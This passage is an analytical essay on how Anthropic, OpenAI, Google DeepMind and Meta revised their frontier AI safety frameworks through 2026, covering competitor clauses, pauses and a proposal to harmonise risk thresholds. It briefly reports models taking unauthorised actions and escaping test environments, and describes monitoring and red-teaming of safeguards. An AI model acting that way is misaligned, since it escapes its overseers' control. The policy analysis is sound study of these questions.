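Amodei calls Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral", and the company's policy supports that description. He suggested that the classifiers weren't good enough for what was coming, not that they had fallen below the policy's minimum standard. Anthropic's leaders therefore applied a stricter standard than the written one. They have not yet written the new standard down, and the policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists July's version 3.4 as current.

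### What Anthropic activated in November

However, Anthropic had activated part of its policy less than two weeks earlier. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish article, relays a Financial Times report of this from the day before the company went public. It also cites CASRAI, a research administration organisation, which noticed a change in Anthropic's filing with the American securities regulator. Anthropic had first written that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development, but by 10 November it had changed this to "has met".

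This evidence is second-hand, but it points to the threshold for automated AI research. As recently as August, Anthropic had publicly concluded that its models had not yet reached that threshold.

At this threshold, version 3.4 requires Anthropic to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic must also assess its models' alignment systematically, pursue the security research described above, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Its own testers must find more ways around its safeguards than the participants in its bug bounty programme do.

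Anthropic had finished a version of that last task before the threshold was met. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed an automated system for attacking its own biological weapons classifiers on 6 October, almost three months early, and had compared the system with bug bounties run between April and September.

None of these measures is a pause. Crossing the threshold makes Anthropic's models "highly capable", so the two situations in which its policy requires a delay could now arise. One requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other requires strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk. Amodei called the November delay voluntary, which suggests that Anthropic thought it was in neither situation. The decision to slow down came from the company's leaders, even after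 it had reached the most consequential threshold in its policy.

### How far practice has come together

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic acted more alike than their frameworks suggested, since a reader of the two documents alone would have expected a halt at OpenAI and very little at Anthropic. Both paused training after their models took unauthorised actions, and both restricted their models' most dangerous cyber abilities to vetted users. Both also check models before their own staff use them. OpenAI now has an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review before internal deployment.

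As in biology in 2025, timing may be part of the explanation, since the two companies ran into similar trouble within weeks of each other. Pauses at two companies also don't show an industry-wide practice. Johnson reports that models from Google and Meta escaped their test environments over the summer as well. Yet Nolan (2026), writing about Anthropic's pause in early September in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, counted Anthropic as only the second leading company to disclose one. Google and Meta may have paused without announcing it, but a practice that outsiders can't see does little to establish a norm.

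There is also some doubt about why the companies acted. Amodei presents Anthropic's delays as costly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives a more mixed assessment: Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choices in ways that are hard to see from outside. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the November announcement came amid mounting criticism from people in AI safety, and that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The rise doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic little, since lost sales would show up later. But because the shares rose, the episode is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if investors punished it for waiting.

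Written rules still matter, even where practice has moved ahead of them, because outsiders can use them to challenge a company's decision. Anyone who thinks OpenAI released Astra too early can argue that its safeguards failed the test for a Critical model. There is no comparable test for when Anthropic's delay should end. Amodei has said that the delay could continue if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, and Anthropic itself will judge that progress.

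## How companies revise their commitments and tie them to rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all revised the safety standards they set for themselves, and several of the revisions made their frameworks more alike. But one feature the frameworks increasingly share is that a company's commitments depend on what its competitors do.

In the table, a change counts as stricter if it makes the company act earlier, do more or disclose more.

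| Version | Date | Main change | Strictness | Compared with peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels and a promise to pause | – | – |
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | Thresholds for separate abilities, more flexible testing | Mostly looser | Closer |
| Anthropic 2.1 | March 2025 | More thresholds, fewer tests defined in advance | Mixed | Little change |
| Anthropic 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | Looser | Little change |
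| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause, regular risk reports | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure | Closer on rivals, further apart on cyberattacks |
| Anthropic 3.1–3.4 | April–July 2026 | Reworded thresholds, more outside review | Mixed | Little change |
| OpenAI beta | December 2023 | Four graded risks | – | – |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | Competitor clause, no persuasion category | Mixed | Closer |
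| OpenAI rewrite | Announced August 2026 | Safeguards throughout training | Apparently unpublished | – |
| Google DeepMind 1 | May 2024 | Critical Capability Levels | – | – |
| Google DeepMind 2 | February 2025 | Recommended security levels | Stricter | Closer on security |
| Google DeepMind 3 | September 2025 | Manipulation threshold, less detail on governance | Mixed | Further apart |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | Lower "tracked" levels | Stricter | Closer on loss of control |
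| Meta, first framework | February 2025 | Ratings for each planned release | – | – |
| Meta, successor | 2026 | Weaker promise to pause | Looser on stopping | Closer |

### Borrowing and loosening, 2024–25

Anthropic's first policy assigned each model a single safety level. Version 2.0 instead set thresholds for individual abilities and kept the term "safety level" for groups of safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already graded abilities separately, so the change removed much of the difference in philosophy that Mowshowitz had noticed between them and Anthropic.

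OpenAI then borrowed from Anthropic and Meta. In footnotes to version 2 of its framework, OpenAI credits Anthropic's updated policy as a parallel for its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards, and says that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

The revision that brought Anthropic closer to its peers also relaxed several of its rules. According to Anthropic's change log, version 2.0 allowed six months' worth of improvements between full assessments instead of three. It dropped the sixfold safety margin, and a model that could survive and copy itself would now prompt more testing instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. In return, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, whereas before it could rely on tests specified in advance. Making that case can be more demanding, because tests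 that find nothing aren't enough, but the case is harder for outsiders to check.

Anthropic based some of these changes on its own lapses. When it reviewed its first year under the framework, it found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, had left basic elicitation techniques out of some of them, and in one domain had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. Version 2.0 relaxed the rules on timing and the margin. Anthropic had decent reasons, since a tight schedule had produced rushed tests and nobody could estimate the margin reliably. But a framework is supposed to constrain a company even when its rules are inconvenient, and Anthropic responded partly by changing the rules.

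The two revisions in 2025 were smaller. Version 2.1 added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold in two. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Anthropic would soon have had to meet that commitment, because it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards less than two months later. Version 2.2's exclusion of sophisticated insiders took effect in the same month as those safeguards.

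Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is harder to classify. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for deciding when a risk was sufficiently low. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the standard for safeguards was so vague.

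Version 2 also moved nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating models into a research category, and removed persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but didn't think this was a reason for OpenAI to stop tracking it. He put OpenAI's argument to its o3 model, and the response described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and included a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category.

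Removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework brought OpenAI closer to both of its main peers, until Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold that September. OpenAI has since returned to the subject for regulators, in a May 2026 document on legal obligations. The document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, although the framework has no threshold for either.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral promise

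From 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause that did not depend on what other companies did. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises it, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, which Anthropic does not commit to doing unilaterally.

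Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. The public faces the combined risk from every developer's models. If one developer stops to work on safety while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the developer that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

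Anthropic's second reason was that lists of controls written in advance had proved too rigid, so it now recommends that developers argue convincingly that their models are safe. It would prefer outside bodies to judge those arguments, ideally under national rules that different countries try to harmonise. In the meantime, standards organisations or auditors could judge them voluntarily.

The new version also added requirements for Anthropic to publish risk reports, which cover some models it uses only internally, and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Outsiders therefore learn more about Anthropic's models than they did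 under the old policy, but have fewer grounds to say that it must stop.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". But he argued that it had never really been bound, because it could always revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

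Karnofsky is right about the text, but the change still matters. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to pause unless it publicly revised its commitments, and the warning tied such a revision to what other companies were doing. Anthropic has now removed that obligation before any competitor forced the choice. It no longer has to announce an exception when the old policy would have required a pause, so critics lose the chance to object to one.

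Critics, including one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, also worried about the effect on other companies' frameworks. GovAI notes that such frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, so a weaker framework could affect more than the company that wrote it.

The roadmap only partly replaces the promise. Anthropic counts the old policy's "forcing function" as a success, meaning that its requirements pushed teams to finish difficult safety work. The company hopes that public goals will do the same, and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because the goal is out of reach. But missing a roadmap goal mainly causes embarrassment, whereas missing a deadline under the old policy could have delayed a model.

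The timing of the rewrite can be read in more than one way. On 10 February, two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its lower threshold for AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, had described that threshold as the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. The current policy has only a much higher research threshold, and the required explanation has moved to the industry recommendations, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee.

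A sceptic would say that Anthropic moved a threshold it was about to cross. A defender could answer that nobody could tell where the threshold was, and that Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on sabotage risk without waiting to cross it. The dates fit both accounts. Either way, Anthropic will now make a comparable commitment only at a much later stage of automation.

The four revisions since then have been more modest. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause when its policy did not require a pause, which readers had found unclear. Another revision that month let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. July's version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public report, but lets the company share the fully unredacted version with as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.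 Version 3.4 was still in force in early December.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its framework needed rewriting too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI told reporters that the breach was only one reason for its new measures, and that it was raising its standards generally because its models were becoming more capable.

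Version 2 of OpenAI's framework concentrates on what a model can do and what must happen before release, with extra requirements during development mainly at the Critical level. The breach exposed a problem that can arise earlier, when a model still in development acts in ways its developers did not intend. OpenAI described an approach that would build on the framework by combining monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment.

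OpenAI appears not to have published the new version by early December 2026. In version 2, published in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra reached that level while version 2 was still in force. When OpenAI announced this on 1 September, it still referred readers to version 2, and the November system card for GPT-6.2 used the same categories and labels.

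OpenAI therefore worked out its first safeguards for a Critical model in announcements rather than in its framework. This may have been unavoidable, since it is hard to write detailed rules for a kind of model nobody has built. But a company that sets the standard while deciding whether to release a model has an incentive to choose one it can meet.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, may indicate what the rewritten framework will contain. It divides safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. If the new framework makes these safeguards binding, OpenAI will have stricter rules for internal models than it has now, and will be closer to Anthropic, whose risk reports already cover internal use.

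### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. Version 2 recommended security levels for its thresholds, version 3 added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, and the April 2026 update added two tracked levels for less extreme risks. Over the same period, the framework became vaguer about its thresholds and about who makes decisions, which gives outsiders less to hold the company to. SaferAI marked it down for this vagueness.

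Meta replaced its 2025 framework in 2026. Like the other three companies, it weakened its promise to pause, even though its overall grade from the Future of Life Institute rose.

### Three ways of depending on rivals

A competitor clause makes a company's commitment depend on what other developers do. OpenAI and Anthropic have detailed ones. Anterola and colleagues discuss these alongside a remark in Google DeepMind's framework that its measures will effectively reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

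| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What depends on rivals | Whether it may lower its safeguards | How well its measures protect society | Whether it must delay a model |
| What brings the clause into effect | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | No specific event | Anthropic has a clear lead, or every rival with such a model can show that it has contained the risk |
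| If the company is unsure about its rivals | Safeguards stay as they are | Not specified | No obligation to delay |

OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has acted this way before it adjusts its own safeguards. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, with information to support that claim.

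These conditions for a formal adjustment are fairly demanding, but none of them applies when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. In making that decision, the group considers, among other things, the baseline risk from comparable models that other companies have deployed. It could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because a risky model was already available, without OpenAI having to announce that it had lowered a standard.

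Anthropic's clause instead creates an obligation when the evidence about rivals is favourable. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing highly capable models, it must delay until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk, Anthropic must delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

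Neither obligation applies if a careless competitor is close behind. The word "all" makes the second one particularly easy to escape. Suppose Anthropic has four such competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of making a strong case for safety. The chance that all four do is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

so Anthropic would more often than not have no duty to match them, even though each one is probably careful. It also needs strong evidence that they are, and it admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

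A third provision could raise standards more often. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better protection, and could match it at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match it. The provision applies to one protection at a time and doesn't depend on every competitor behaving well. But Anthropic doesn't have to delay a model while it catches up.

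If Anthropic uses rivals to justify going ahead when the industry-wide risk is high, its risk report must compare its models and protections with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, discuss the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. OpenAI's formal clause also requires public acknowledgement, so both companies at least make it harder to lower a standard quietly by pointing to a competitor.

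Google DeepMind's remark describes the same problem but sets no rule for what the company would do if other developers offered less protection.

A company's commitments can also depend on rivals without a competitor clause. Meta's 2025 framework included other companies' most advanced models in its baseline, so a dangerous release by a competitor could make Meta's next model look less risky. This has a similar practical effect to a competitor clause, but nobody has to confirm what the rival did or announce a change.

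### The pull toward the least strict company

Suppose three companies' safeguards stop 95, 90 and 60 of every 100 attempts at misuse, and all three companies have a clause like OpenAI's. Once the two stricter companies confirm that the third has released an equally dangerous model, both could consider weakening their safeguards to just above its level, perhaps to 61. Each could argue that this adds little risk because attackers already have the weaker model. But at the strictest company, successful attempts would rise from 5 to 39 in every 100, almost eightfold. The third company would have no new reason to improve, and if its safeguards later stopped only 40, the others could weaken theirs again.

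OpenAI's conditions make so large a drop unlikely. Attackers do not all move freely between companies, so such a drop would probably raise the overall risk, and few executives would want to announce it. But the requirement to stay "more protective" than the rival sets a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards. The protection the clause guarantees therefore depends on the least careful company with a comparable model.

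Anterola and colleagues argue that standards can fall even if no company invokes a clause. Outsiders cannot easily compare or audit thresholds, so a company can choose a weak one and still claim to meet commitments like everyone else's. Its competitors then face pressure to match it. To address this, they propose a minimum standard that applies to every company and leaves each free to be stricter.

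In its defence, Anthropic argues that promising to stop alone could make matters worse. This holds only if rivals would carry on at roughly the same speed, they are less careful than the company that stops, and that company does more good at the frontier than it would by stopping. The first assumption is plausible for a long pause, especially where several companies are close together. The second can't be true of every company that makes the argument, although two companies can both be right if they mean the same less careful rival.

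OpenAI made a similar case in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, which proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. According to the summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and suggested that all developers be required to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed limits. The proposal did not specify where the first limit should be or what evidence a developer would need to pass it.

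Common rules are a reasonable answer if a company that holds back alone would fall too far behind its competitors. But companies may not have had to weaken their own promises while waiting for those rules. A promise to pause can influence others long before anyone has to act on it, because competitors can match it and legislators can copy it. Anthropic and OpenAI also both delayed important work in 2026 without waiting for an agreement. Those delays lasted weeks or a few months, so they don't show that a company could stop for a year and remain influential, but they suggest that it could promise shorter pauses unconditionally and make only the longer ones depend on what its rivals do.

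## An attempt to put different thresholds on one scale

Setting a common minimum standard for every company requires a unit that fits thresholds with very different wording. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola and colleagues, July 2026) proposes measuring misuse thresholds by the expected harm a model adds each year, and thresholds for automated AI research by the speed of progress.

The idea came from Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation. In a funding appeal, *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, CeSIA had argued for such work on the grounds that diverging thresholds put careful companies at a disadvantage. It cited the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for the speed of AI research as an example, and hoped to write harmonised thresholds into the European Union's code of practice.

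### Risk thresholds and risk models

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits how likely and severe the resulting harm may be. American aviation regulators, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur no more than once per billion flight hours.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that AI companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that decision to help set their capability thresholds. A company could then measure the risks from hacking and biological weapons in the same unit, so that it didn't accidentally tolerate far more danger from one than from the other. But Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to settle any decision alone, and warned that companies would have an incentive to produce low ones. Companies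 using the same unit could also still set different limits. In a survey of other industries cited in the paper, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

Estimating how much harm a model's abilities could cause requires a risk model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps: choose scenarios, break them into quantities that experts can estimate, estimate the risk without AI, pick test results that indicate how much AI helps, have experts translate those results into changes in the quantities, and combine the estimates into a range of outcomes.

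A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), includes a simple calculation for one ransomware scenario. Ten criminal groups each attempt 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $0.8 million of damage:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

### The formula

Anterola and colleagues build on this multiplication. They subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, then adjust for how the company releases the model:

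added harm = s × (N₁ × P₁ × H − N₀ × P₀ × H)

N is the number of attempted attacks in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm each successful attack causes. The subscript 0 stands for a world without AI and 1 for a world with the model. The exposure factor, s, compares a release condition with ordinary public access, for which s is 1.

Exposure has five parts. Four are multiplied together: how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it, and how often monitoring misses them. The fifth, leakage through routes such as stolen weights, is added at the end. Suppose a company's vetting lets in 5% of the relevant criminals, who keep 80% of the model's ability, work at half speed and escape detection 40% of the time. With leakage of 1%, exposure would be

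0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.01 = 0.018

or 1.8% of public access. More than half of that comes from leakage, so better vetting alone could not get this company below 1%.

### The cyber example

For harm without AI, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which reviews 27 earlier estimates and builds its own from victim surveys and security spending data.

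Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. Phishing, for example, gets 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, released to the public, would lead to 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these would succeed. They count only the extra attempts, so there is no baseline left to subtract:

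0.20 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The ten kinds of attack together add $67.9 billion a year. About 73% of this comes from common crimes such as phishing, basic malware, email fraud and ransomware against small firms. Nearly all the rest comes from ransomware and data theft at larger companies. The paper uses a 60% success rate for these attacks on larger companies because Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

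The limit they compare this with is $1 billion, a figure from California's AI safety law, SB 53. To stay below it, a company's safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of public access:

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 0.015

All the results rise and fall in proportion to the baseline. The table gives the added harm in billions of dollars a year.

| Release condition | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
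|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public access | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted users only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use only | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

With the lowest baseline, exposure could be as high as 7.4% of public access. With the highest, it would have to be below 0.74%.

### How much depends on guesses

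Only the $500 billion total and the results from the simulated network come from outside evidence. Anterola and colleagues guessed the division among kinds of attack, the number of extra attempts, most of the success rates and all the exposure factors, and they call these guesses placeholders for better data. Murray and colleagues prescribe giving each input a range and simulating the combined uncertainty, but Anterola and colleagues skipped this step.

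Some of the guesses look doubtful. The paper attributes $155 billion a year in damage to the two kinds of ransomware. The companion paper cites an estimate that victims worldwide paid $813 million in ransoms in 2024, and in its own scenario the damage is about five times the ransom. That would put the total cost of ransomware at roughly $4 billion. Unreported payments could explain part of the difference, but probably not a factor of nearly 40. The 60% success rate for attacks on larger companies also looks doubtful, because multiplying the paper's estimates for each stage of such an attack gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it.

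Other simplifications make the total too low. If AI also raised the success rate from 10% to 12% for the 80 million phishing attempts that would have happened anyway, phishing alone would cost another $16 billion.

Even so, the finding about public access is fairly robust to errors in the guesses. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that an increase in cybercrime of only about 0.2% would add $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues' guesses amount to an increase of almost 14%, so they could be far too high without changing the result. The finding about vetted users is much weaker, because the estimate is under the limit by a factor of three and depends entirely on exposure factors that nobody has measured.

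The omission of defence is a more serious problem, because including it could turn the estimated increase in harm into a decrease. The models that help criminals also help companies find and repair flaws. Anterola and colleagues count none of these benefits, and respond that even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from common crimes, about $18 billion would remain. But this assumes that defenders can only cancel the extra attacks. Better defences could also prevent some of the $500 billion in existing damage, and a 14% reduction in that damage would offset the whole estimated increase. Lukosiute and colleagues think AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial, though they expect small firms and poorer countries to gain less from better defences.

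The estimate and the limit also cover different things. SB 53's $1 billion applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a year's total, mostly from millions of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the legal figure only as an order of magnitude. A model of large incidents, such as the one in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, would fit the law better. That paper covers only self-spreading malware like WannaCry and NotPetya, and estimates how much damage AI would add by helping moderately skilled attackers build the rare exploits that such worms need.

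The choice of limit affects the result at least as much as the inputs do. OpenAI's standard for severe harm is hundreds of billions of dollars. By that standard, $67.9 billion would be acceptable and Mythos Preview could be released to the public without restrictions. Converting thresholds into dollars is useful because it makes such disagreements visible, but it doesn't settle them.

Lukosiute and colleagues, whose work supplies the baseline, conclude that total cybercrime figures are too uncertain for setting risk thresholds or detecting AI's effect. They would prefer a standing panel of experts to track specific signs, such as AI-written code in malware. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), reporting on a workshop of 22 experts in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, warn that data on attacks carried out without AI will become scarce as criminals adopt it, which may make it harder to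 know what "without AI" means. They find no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. One alternative they discuss, a network of linked probabilities, can include defences and how the stages of an attack depend on each other, but it needs many more estimates.

### A cyber floor without the dollar figures

Anterola and colleagues reply that their lowest cyber floor doesn't depend on the harm estimate. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completed the whole simulated network attack at least once, with a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts fixed in advance. No pre-2026 model had done this, so they regard the first completion as a real change in ability. They also think "more than zero" is easier to defend than a figure such as 5%. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have crossed this floor in April 2026, when only OpenAI's framework required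 a response.

The reply is mostly right about the trigger. The dollar estimate gives little reason to put the floor at the first completion. By the paper's calculation, a model that never completes the attack still adds $49.9 billion a year by helping with phishing and other common crimes. GPT-5.5's two completions in ten raise this only to $55.9 billion. A company that applied the $1 billion limit would have had to restrict much weaker models. The case for the floor therefore depends on the belief that unaided hacking is a distinct danger, which is plausible but doesn't come from the formula.

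The floor also has a statistical flaw. To stop a single lucky attempt from deciding the matter, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With the kind of interval they chose, that is true after even one success. One completion in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so the safeguard has no effect. The number of attempts matters a great deal, however. A model with a true success rate of 5% would cross the floor about 40% of the time in ten attempts and about 92% of the time in fifty:

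1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Companies would therefore have to agree on one number of attempts, not merely fix their own in advance.

A common standard needs to specify how strong safeguards must be, as well as what triggers them. Otherwise, two companies could cross the floor on the same day and respond very differently. The paper's only figure for safeguard strength, the 1.5% exposure limit, depends on the dollar estimate.

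Anterola and colleagues intend to add higher floors for discovering unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets. These floors matter more now that OpenAI has released a model it rates Critical, since the lowest floor cannot distinguish that model from GPT-5.5.

### Why there is no number for biological weapons

The same formula applies to biological weapons, with harm measured in casualties, but none of its three quantities has a usable estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a full attempt succeeds, and the casualties are hypothetical. Researchers can use reported losses to correct a bad estimate of cybercrime, but for biological attacks they have only expert judgment.

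Anterola and colleagues do describe how they would estimate the chance of success. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of completing each one. If AI doubles the chance of completing the planning stage, it can at most double the chance of the whole attack, and a very difficult laboratory stage still keeps the total low. Where attackers have several ways to complete a stage, the stage is easier than any single route. Three independent routes that each work 10% of the time give a 27% chance that at least one works:

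1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

The existing tests don't supply the numbers for such a model. AI models already score near the maximum on questions about planning, and no test covers the final stages. Anthropic's trials with experts cover most of the process, but outsiders can't repeat them. The trial results also show no clear trend. The experts' protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than its predecessor.

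The paper therefore only specifies how a future floor would work. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, with ranges, and a computer would simulate the combinations. The floor would take effect if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a set ratio, perhaps a doubling of the chance of success, and the uplift came mainly from the difficult physical stages.

This rule would be stricter than it may sound, because a 10% chance that the model at least doubles an attacker's prospects would be enough to trigger it. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the 90th percentile of the estimated improvement on a typical task is about 2.1-fold, so a similar rule for single tasks would be triggered by a result that most readers would call inconclusive. That may be the right policy for a danger this severe, but companies would have to agree to it explicitly.

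### The speed of AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for a threshold that the three leading companies have already implicitly accepted. They don't try to estimate harm, because there is no precedent to base an estimate on.

They first show that OpenAI's fivefold threshold and Anthropic's twofold one are closer than they look. Anthropic's applies to progress over a year, while OpenAI's requires the faster pace for only "several months". A year at double speed yields one extra year of progress. If "several" means three, OpenAI's threshold requires the same amount, since three months at five times the normal speed yields fifteen months' progress, twelve more than usual. CeSIA's example of divergence is therefore partly a difference in wording. But if "several" means six, OpenAI's threshold requires two extra years of progress. Even if it means three, society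 would have only a quarter as long to adjust to the extra year of progress as it would under Anthropic's threshold.

The proposed floor is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. To measure it, Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They divide the difference between two models' scores by the time between their releases, and compare the result with the company's rate in an earlier, fixed period. For Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days apart, the calculation is

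(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's models improved by about 16.4 points a year. Progress to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times as fast. To reach five times the earlier rate, Mythos Preview would have needed to gain 30 points instead of 16.

Outsiders can make this calculation from published scores, which is an advantage over thresholds that depend on a company's view of its own research. But the normal rate in the example comes from only two models, and a company could lower its measured speed by delaying a release. The index also can't show whether an acceleration came from AI or from buying more computing power. Anterola and colleagues answer that unusually fast progress deserves attention whatever its cause, because it brings every other danger closer. That is reasonable, but it makes the floor a different kind of rule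 from the companies' own, which are about automation.

A larger concern is that the floor takes effect late. It measures progress that a company made before its newest model could contribute, and Anterola and colleagues chose the more lenient of the two speeds so that every company could accept it. The upper end of METR's main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is 2.8 times the earlier rate, far below five times. On that figure, the proposed floor would have required nothing of Anthropic in November 2026, when the company had apparently already met its own threshold.

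## How imitation and industry bodies spread common practices

Unless a government imposes the floors that Anterola and colleagues propose, companies would have to adopt them voluntarily. They can copy one another, work from the same outside advice, or agree on limits directly. Copying has already changed some frameworks, spreading looser practices as well as stricter ones. Direct agreement could go further, but by early December 2026 the companies had only proposed it, and it carries a legal risk that copying mostly avoids.

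### The race to the top

Dario Amodei thinks competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he described Anthropic's aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". He explained how this works in his second essay, on 30 November. When Anthropic becomes known for a responsible practice, some recruits choose it for that reason, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

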